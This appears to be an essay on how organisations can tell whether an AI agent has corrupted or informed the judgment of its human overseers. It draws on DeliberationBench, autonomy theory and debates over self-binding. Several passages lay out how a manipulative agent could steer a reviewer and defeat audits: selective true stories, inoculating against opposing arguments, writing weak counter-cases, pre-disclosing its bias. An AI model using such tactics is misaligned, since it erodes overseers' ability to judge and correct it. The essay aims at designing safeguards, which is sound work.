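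*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting, nuclear power and how human-like chatbots should be. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models popular in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

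The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who took part in them said their views had changed. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include ordinary inconsistency.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking to an AI with the average change in the deliberative poll. The two changes were positively correlated. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% of the time for the chatbot proposals. Among people who had talked about travel there was no significant correlation, so the match came from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot. Noise in both sets of averages probably makes the relationship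 look weaker than it is.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points after the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. People's views became slightly more spread out after they talked to an AI, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

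The six models showed no reliable difference in how they changed people's views, even though participants rated some conversations as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. An organisation therefore can't assume that two overseers act as a check on each other because they use different models, or that an AI has little effect on staff who find it unconvincing.

A correlation can also miss the kind of change in the account-recovery case. Suppose deliberation moves support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and an AI moves it by +1, +2 and +3. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but the AI has made people two points more favourable to every proposal than deliberation did. To detect general leniency, an auditor has to compare the size of the changes as well as their pattern.

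Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the benchmark depends on the assumption that deliberative polls change opinions mainly through good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. This is plausible, since the organisers design the polls for this purpose. But somebody has to choose what goes into the briefings, and confident speakers may sway a group. If such things caused much of the change, an AI with the same slant would score well and one that corrected the slant would score badly. A match between the AI and the polls would then show only that they share a bias.

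Even if the assumption holds, an AI could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, but don't consider a perfect one ideal or want developers to train models towards it. They also have to assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed its mind in a similar way.

No public poll covers incomplete proof of identity, but an organisation could run a small one. Unexposed people would read accounts from fraud victims and from customers who were wrongly refused, question specialists and then judge the test cases. If their approvals rose from 40 to 54, the reviewer's 55 approvals would look like learning. If they rose only to 41, the organisation should find out what the reviewer had been reading.

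A rise to 54 still would not clear the agent. The second history could also have led the reviewer to a sound standard by luck, and the same agent might push the next reviewer too far. A skilled manipulator could also move people no further than the deliberators moved on questions that a poll covers, and push harder on other questions.

### Hearing the best opposing argument

A simpler test is to give the reviewer the strongest case for the old standard and see whether they keep the new one. Here, this could tell the two histories apart. The first reviewer has already read about the thefts, so they would probably keep most of the new standard. The second would be reading about them for the first time and might drop from 55 approvals to 43.

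Some evidence suggests that opposing arguments can undo an AI's influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Arguments for a theory could raise belief in it, but later corrections reversed the effect.

A manipulative agent that expects the test can prepare the reviewer for it. The agent could mention the thefts early, in a weak form, and explain them away. It could also suggest over several months that people who argue for strictness only want to protect themselves from blame. The reviewer would then hear the best opposing argument as an excuse. If the organisation asks the same agent to write that argument, the agent can deliberately write a poor one.

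A sound change can also fail the test, because a skilled debater can talk people out of things they were right to believe. The last speaker may also have an advantage. An organisation can reduce that problem by giving several overseers both cases in random order, but it still needs somebody who can judge whether the two cases are equally well made.

### Persuading people of the opposite

If a method could have persuaded someone of the opposite conclusion equally well, the fact that it persuaded them is no evidence that the conclusion is right. By this standard, being persuaded by an AI is generally a poor guide to what is true. Costello and colleagues found that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that informs them. But instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost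 always refused to promote them.

The result of the test therefore depends on how narrowly we describe the method. "Talking to an AI" can lead people either way, while "talking to an AI that has to be accurate" favours the truth much more. Accuracy is not enough in the account-recovery case, because the agent told only true stories. A different selection of true stories, all about thefts, would presumably have made the reviewer stricter. A fair sample can't be used to argue for either conclusion at will, since it supports whatever the cases support. So the test separates the two histories only if the auditor already knows how the agent chose its stories.

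The test can also let bad influence through. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about how people's values change, imagines a novel that regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists without containing any falsehood or logical error. The novel works because of what it says, and nobody could swap in the opposite message and get the same effect. Readers would say afterward that it had opened their eyes, though before reading it they might have called its effect brainwashing. A manipulator could look for arguments like this, which are powerful in only one direction.

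Some normal influences fail the test. For example, few would call it corruption when people grow attached to their hometown, even though they would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there.

### Endorsing a change after learning how it happened

An organisation could also tell the reviewer exactly how the change came about and ask whether they still accept it. This idea comes from philosophical work on autonomy, the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. Some theories include a historical condition, which means that whether a desire is really someone's own depends partly on how they acquired it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions from the philosopher John Christman. In simpler words:

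1. The person paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. The lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To apply this test to the reviewer, an auditor needs records of what the agent showed and what it omitted. Suppose the agent could have described 60 past cases, 20 of which ended in theft, but it described only one of those 20. The reviewer in the corrupt history might well be angry to learn this and ask to start again. In the benign history, the agent would have described a fair sample, and the reviewer would have little to object to. The test takes little effort and gives the reviewer information they should have anyway.

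However, the influence may have changed the judgment that the test relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that a manipulated person's reflections about themselves may be as tainted as their other decisions. Asking the person whether they endorse their own endorsement raises the same problem again. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but to apply it the auditor must know which influences distort reflection, which is much of what the test was supposed to find out.

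A skilled agent could use this weakness by disclosing its selection in advance. It might tell the reviewer that security training had exposed them to years of stories about fraud, and that the one-sided summaries would restore the balance. The reviewer might read the records and approve of everything in them. The agent could even be right about the training, and the auditor might not know whether it was.

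People can also reject a good change because they dislike how it came about. Someone who discovers they took up a cause mainly to impress a friend may lose interest in it, even though the cause is as worthwhile as before.

### Reaching the same view by different routes

If the reviewer's new standard is sound, other people who think carefully about the same question might reach it without the agent's help. An organisation could test this by asking five unexposed people to study account recovery in different ways, perhaps with one starting from statistics, another from victims' accounts and a third from interviews with customers who were refused. If they each approve between 52 and 57 of the test cases, the reviewer's total of 55 probably doesn't depend on one particular way of studying the question, but it might if their totals range from 41 to 70.

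But thoughtful people may fail to converge even when nobody has manipulated them. Philosophers say someone has reached reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their general principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members all reason this way. Each member was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community had surprising difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria. Wide disagreement among the five people would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had corrupted the reviewer.

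Agreement doesn't prove that a view is sound either, especially if all five people used the same model's summaries. Carlsmith raises the stranger possibility that everyone who reflects for long enough, whatever route they follow, might come to accept the same wrong idea.

Carlsmith mainly examines the popular view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it, for instance after learning all the facts. On this view, people can be mistaken about what is valuable for them, because their present desires can differ from their idealised ones. But the view needs a way to idealise people without replacing their values. That would be easy for a machine whose goal was written in one place, since its designers could add knowledge without changing the goal. Human values are instead a mix of conflicting desires, habits and intuitions that reflection has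 to make coherent, and there may be several ways to do that.

Two people who read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order may end up with different values. We can't settle the matter by asking which kind of reflection a person prefers, because they may be undecided about that too. Asking what they would prefer after reflecting doesn't help much, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the method used on them.

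An organisation can measure a small part of this path dependence by giving two randomly chosen groups the same material on account recovery in opposite orders and comparing their verdicts. If the groups end up ten points apart, a gap of that size between the reviewer and everybody else could arise without corruption.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that all outcomes are equally good, since reflection may lead people to different places and still rule some things out for nearly all of them. Hardly any plausible version of a person would choose, after reflection, to devote their life to eating bricks. Similarly, if the reviewer had begun to approve requests because the agent had written them in a flattering tone, no reasonable course of reflection would support the change. An auditor can call that corruption without a complete theory of good judgment. The shift from 40 to 55 is harder to classify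 because careful people could defend either figure.

### Whether there is a mistake to find

The disagreement about tests stems from a deeper disagreement about what they are testing for. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They can say that a change was a mistake even if the reviewer endorses it, it survives opposing arguments, and every route of reflection leads to it. Huemer, who thinks people have been discovering moral truths, could judge the reviewer's new standard by whether it is closer to one of those truths.

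If values depend on the people who hold them, there may be no such independent standard. Two managers could read all the records, agree on every fact about the thefts and refusals, and still disagree about whether the agent has corrupted the reviewer. If one cares most about keeping thieves out, and the other about people who can't reach their money, the first could think the reviewer has been corrupted and the second that the reviewer has improved, and each would be right by their own standard.

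This has a limited effect on an audit. If realism is true, the managers' question may have a correct answer, but a realist auditor still needs the same imperfect tests as everyone else to find it. Realists and their opponents can both object to an agent that hides relevant cases, because hiding them leaves the reviewer less able to pursue any aim, whether that is preventing theft or helping honest customers. Christiano hoped that equally capable defenders could recognise such influence from its pattern over time. In the account-recovery case, they would compare the stories the agent told with all the stories it could have told. An auditor can do this without first deciding how many requests the reviewer should approve.

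## Whether earlier values should bind the later self

No test reliably separates corruption from learning, so an organisation might decide, before its overseers start working with AI, that their current standards will prevail over any they come to hold later. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people may bind themselves in this way. Their examples don't involve AI, but the same objections would apply to an oversight panel that bound itself.

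### Parfit's Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

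In middle age he does ask her. Normally, the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit accepts an exception when something impairs the recipient's judgment, such as addiction, extreme pain or extraordinary temptation. But the husband is thinking clearly. If his wife is still bound, she must have made her promise to somebody else.

Parfit's view of personal identity gives her a way to think so. On this view, a person's survival over time is like a nation's. It consists of connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, that can be stronger or weaker. When these connections are very weak, we can speak of an earlier self and a later one. The wife may then feel that the young man she married is gone, and that nobody else can release her.

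*Parfit and the Russians* uses this reasoning against the nobleman, arguing that if one self can't make promises on behalf of another, the young man had no right to sign away his later self's inheritance. Parfit seems to treat the nobleman as two people when the husband asks for release, but as one when the young man disposes of the land. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, adds that the wife's present husband has a strong interest in the land, and asks why a promise to someone who no longer exists should outweigh it.

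A defender could answer that people make irreversible gifts all the time. If the young man already owned the land and gave it away now, few would say he had robbed his later self. The answer is weaker in his case because he doesn't own the land yet.

Unlike the nobleman, overseers judge on behalf of an organisation and the people its systems affect. The standard therefore belongs to neither the January panel nor the December panel, and it matters more which panel is likely to judge better.

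### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2009) says the title essay of his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* discusses this kind of precommitment, or self-binding.

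Verbeek (2007) gives Elster's definition of commitment as acting now to remove some of the options one would otherwise have later. Elster thinks Ulysses needs the ropes because of what a preference is. If preferring something just means choosing it when it is available, nobody can choose against their preference at the time, so good intentions won't hold Ulysses once he prefers to go to the Sirens.

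The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) gives an everyday example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At one o'clock, someone would most like to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that after logging on they will want to stay for thirty. Suppose they now value five minutes at 10, no time at 6 and thirty minutes at 2 (invented figures). They will therefore stay off and get 6. An app that logs them off after five minutes would give them 10 minus its cost, so it is worth having if it costs less than 4.

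Binding can therefore make a temptation safer to face as well as harder to give in to. If a panel can't loosen a safety rule for a month, its members can read an AI's persuasive case against the rule without the risk of acting on it immediately.

Some philosophers think that firm resolve can replace external constraints. Under resolute choice, a person picks the best plan at the start and then follows it exactly. Pettigrew objects that anyone who had a plan for their whole life could then never act on a new preference, and asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have such a tight grip.

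Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since both the man who orders the ropes and the man who begs to be free are their captain. They have good reasons to trust the first. Circe has warned him about this particular danger, the song affects him only while he can hear it, and afterwards he will be glad they disobeyed. Pettigrew suggests that we side with the earlier preference in such cases perhaps because the change is short and reverses itself. The nobleman's change lasts, and drift over months of oversight work may be more like his than like Ulysses', especially if what overseers pick up while using AI stays with them after they stop.

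### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

An advance directive is an instruction about medical care for a time when the patient can no longer decide. The hardest cases involve people who asked doctors not to prolong their lives if they developed dementia, and who now have dementia and seem to enjoy their lives.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues for following the earlier directive. He thinks we respect people's choices because autonomy lets them shape a whole life by their own values. Someone who cares about the character of that life will also care how it ends, so respecting their autonomy means following the directive. He calls this precedent autonomy. He prefers this account to the view that we respect choices because people usually know their own interests best. That view would give directives little authority, because people are poor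 judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced.

To test the idea, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day that they did. If he begs while deranged by an accident, they should refuse, at least if he would recover and be appalled to have received it. Dworkin accepts the harsh result that, in dementia, a patient's right to autonomy can require doctors to deny treatment the patient now pleads for. He allows that there may be other good reasons, such as humanity, to give it anyway.

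Dresser replies that the patient now has interests of their own. A person who has forgotten why they signed a directive gains nothing from having it followed, and may lose a life they enjoy. If the psychological connections between the earlier and later self have become weak enough, Parfit's view even suggests that one person is deciding another's fate. Dresser (2018) adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being, and that patients with dementia often adapt. In an earlier reply, *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

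Defenders of directives can answer both points. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* notes that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that we don't usually cancel them for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Dworkin's later work answers the point about present interests. Some interests concern experiences, such as enjoying a game, and lapse when the enjoyment does. Others concern what a person values. If a sailor cared about preserving a wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for the sailor's sake even after he or she dies. By the same reasoning, doctors can serve a patient's earlier interest in avoiding what the patient saw as the indignity of dementia.

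The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes the distinction Dworkin draws between people who can run their own lives and people who can't. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to act on their values but still care deeply about their family. Jaworska thinks that such a person's present values should count and that others should help the person act on them. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further and argues that respect for autonomy covers only desires that a person still has.

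For overseers, the most important part of Dworkin's argument is the case of the competent Jehovah's Witness. An overseer whose standards have shifted can still reason, hold a job and explain a decision. Dworkin would let such a person overrule their own earlier document. His argument therefore supports binding overseers only if AI has damaged their ability to judge, which is a much stronger claim than that it has changed their minds.

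Dworkin also requires an actual past decision about the circumstances that have arisen, not a guess about what the person would have wanted. Dresser describes how a Massachusetts court allowed doctors to end dialysis for Earle Spring, a conscious 78-year-old, because his wife and son thought he would have wanted to stop. Spring had earlier accepted the treatment and, according to press reports, had told nurses he wanted to live. An organisation that lets a computer model of its January overseers overrule its December overseers would rely on a similar guess.

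### What the later self may know

The later self has usually seen more. Dresser's patients know from experience what life with dementia is like, and an overseer in December knows how an AI agent behaved in thousands of real cases. Some experiences also change what people value in ways they can't foresee. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences, and *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (Persad 2020) discusses Emily Walsh's attempt to use the idea against Dworkin's defence of directives.

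People may even set out to change their values. According to *The Art of Decision Making*, the philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people "aspire" to become someone new by gradually trying on values they hope to have one day. For example, a person who doesn't yet love classical music may take a class in it because they suspect it is worth loving. They can't fully explain what is good about it, since that is what they hope to learn. If they bound themselves to their present tastes, they would defeat their own purpose.

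This is a good argument against freezing the standards of a panel that knows it is inexperienced. But Callard's aspirants work towards a change they want, whereas an overseer who becomes more lenient after reading a year of AI summaries may never have wanted to. The argument supports accepting that change only if the overseer was trying to learn something and the summaries helped. An AI could also suggest the aspiration, for instance by praising overseers who are "growing beyond" rigid rules.

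### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew looks for a middle way between obeying the past and ignoring it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of successive selves with different values. One of his examples is Fernando, who could bind himself now to give 10% of his pension to charity but expects to prefer his children by the time he retires. Pettigrew proposes that whoever has to decide should use a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves:

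value of an option = Σ (weight of each self × value of the option to that self)

Suppose the nobleman is 45 and can still decide what to do with the land. All the figures here are invented.

| Self | Weight | Value of giving the land away | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Age 45 | 0.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Age 65 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | 4.5 | 5.1 |

He should keep the land, but only by a small margin. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 instead, giving it away wins by 5.4 to 4.2. So the method doesn't settle the dispute until somebody has chosen the weights, and Pettigrew spends the second part of the book on how to choose them. The method also requires a common scale for different selves. If the young man uses bigger numbers for everything, he gets more influence than his weight alone would give him.

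Giving weight to future values is dangerous when somebody can shape them. With the second set of weights, a manipulator who could make the 65-year-old value the land at 20 instead of 9 would raise the average for keeping it from 4.2 to 6.4, reversing the decision before the change had happened. An AI developer who expects overseers to grow more lenient shouldn't count that as a reason for looser rules today.

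Still, the average offers more protection than asking people afterwards whether they endorse a change. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew uses the aggregate approach to look for a better test than later approval. Under such a test, the values people had before the nudge can still have some influence.

### The reflection principle

The argument about the later self's experience has a close relative in the theory of belief. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which says how people should treat their own future opinions:

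P(*A* | my later probability for *A* will be *r*) = *r*

If you learn that tomorrow you will be 80% confident that a program is safe, you should be 80% confident today. Your later self will normally know everything you know now and more, so it makes sense to defer to it as you would to a better-informed colleague.

The standard exception is when you expect your future judgment to be impaired. Someone who knows that six drinks will make them feel sure they can drive safely shouldn't be any more confident now that they could. They should give their car keys to a friend, which is a form of binding. Ulysses is in the same position, because he knows the Sirens' song will make a fatal course look attractive.

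This is the most natural defence of binding overseers, but it needs independent evidence that the later overseers' judgment is impaired. If an organisation distrusts its future overseers only because they will disagree with its present ones, it could dismiss any change of mind in the same way. Better evidence might come from an experiment in which people working with a similar AI adopted a known error, as Vicente and Matute's participants did.

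Often the organisation will be unsure whether a change in its overseers' opinion will come from learning or from impaired judgment. To use invented figures, suppose the overseers now think there is a 30% chance that a type of action is safe, and learn that in a year they will be 90% confident. They think there is a 60% chance that the change will come from learning, in which case they would accept the 90%, and a 40% chance that it will come from impaired judgment, in which case they would stay at 30%. Their confidence should now be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, which gives the later opinion some weight but not full authority.

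The principle concerns beliefs, so it applies more easily to whether an action is safe than to how much risk is acceptable. Pettigrew discusses it in connection with the idea that there is one true set of values. If no such set exists, a later self may have different values without knowing more about what is valuable.

### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Some people with severe mental illness already use self-binding directives to instruct clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they then refuse. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

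Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey that a charity had sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. The researchers studied the reasons given by 565 of them. In this group, 82% were in favour, partly because neutral respondents were much less likely to give a reason.

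Among the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive should take effect only once a person had lost the capacity to decide, as Dworkin's view would require.

Of the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One described mania as a happy and productive state that psychiatrists wrongly see as purely destructive. Half of the opponents and nearly all of the neutral respondents had practical concerns, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the document.

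The survey may overstate support for self-binding. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But many respondents had relevant personal experience. They had lived with a diagnosis for 13 years on average, and 62% had been in hospital because of their mental health.

That experience is also the main difference between people with bipolar disorder and overseers. People with the disorder can recover, look back on an episode and compare how they thought in each state. An overseer who drifts slowly may never return to the old way of judging, and has no earlier episode to learn from. The survey therefore supports binding much more strongly against a recognisable, temporary impairment than against gradual change.

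### Forms of binding for an oversight body

An oversight body can bind itself more or less tightly, and the arguments above support different forms of binding. Nobody appears to have tested any of these forms as a safeguard against AI influence.

**A veto** gives someone else the role of the nobleman's wife in Parfit's case. Before loosening a rule, the panel might need the consent of a few people who have not worked with the AI. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, they could refuse a change but not propose one. A veto fits cases like Parfit's, where the change is lasting and the person can't be expected to reverse it. But the veto-holders may drift too, just as the wife may lose her ideals, so the organisation has to check them as well.

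The Ulysses case supports a delay because its temptation passes. A panel could vote to loosen a rule, wait a month without further contact with the AI's arguments, and vote again. If the AI's influence lasts longer than the delay, the second vote will repeat the first. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot still influenced moral ratings after two weeks.

**A supermajority rule** gives earlier values some weight but not the final say, much as Pettigrew's average does. Requiring nine of twelve members to agree before a rule changes has the same effect as giving the earlier panel five votes for the old rule, about 29% of the total, and deciding by a simple majority of all 17.

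A rule could have **an expiry date**, so that it lapses after a year, for example, unless the panel renews it. This addresses Dresser's point that people forecast badly and the survey respondents' worry about outdated documents. Parfit's view also supports it, since the panel living under the rule becomes less connected to the panel that made it as members leave and change.

The exception to the reflection principle supports **binding the later self only under conditions named in advance**, as does Dworkin's demand for a decision that anticipated the circumstances. For example, a panel could agree not to loosen a rule if the AI under review wrote the only briefing, or if the last audit found that the panel's approval rate had risen five points more than a reference group's. Otherwise, the panel could still change its mind. The conditions should be facts that an outsider can check, not the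 panel's opinion of its own judgment.

### How a bound panel locks in a mistake

Suppose that in January a panel of twelve allows an AI agent to change customers' access rights without review, and requires nine votes to change this rule. By July, incidents show that the agent sometimes leaves former employees' accounts open. If each member has a 70% chance of recognising the mistake, a simple majority would vote to correct it 88% of the time, but nine members would do so only 49% of the time. The table compares this with two cases in which the rule is sound and an AI wrongly persuades members to change it. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that members decide independently.

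| Situation | Rule changes with 7 votes | Rule changes with 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is a mistake, and each member has a 70% chance of seeing it | 88% | 49% |
| The rule is sound, and the AI persuades each member with a 50% chance | 39% | 7% |
| The rule is sound, and the AI persuades each member with an 80% chance | 98% | 79% |

The supermajority rule protects well against a moderately persuasive AI but poorly against a very persuasive one, and it also blocks many corrections.

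An expiry date can free the panel from the mistaken rule. If keeping the rule takes seven votes, there is a 4% chance that enough members miss the problem for it to be renewed. But a sound rule would also lapse 61% of the time if an AI had a 50% chance of persuading each member to oppose it. The organisation could ask people who have not been exposed to the AI to vote on renewals, provided they know enough about what happened during the year.

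Binding in one direction avoids part of the trade-off. The panel could require nine votes to give an agent more freedom but only seven to take it away. The January mistake would then be as easy to correct as any ordinary decision. A rule that is too strict would still be hard to change, and it can prevent people from gathering evidence that it is too strict. If the panel had forbidden the agent to change access rights, nobody would learn whether it could do so safely, and members who proposed testing this might look as if the AI had won them over. A small trial, with a person checking every change before it takes effect, could supply that evidence without loosening the rule.
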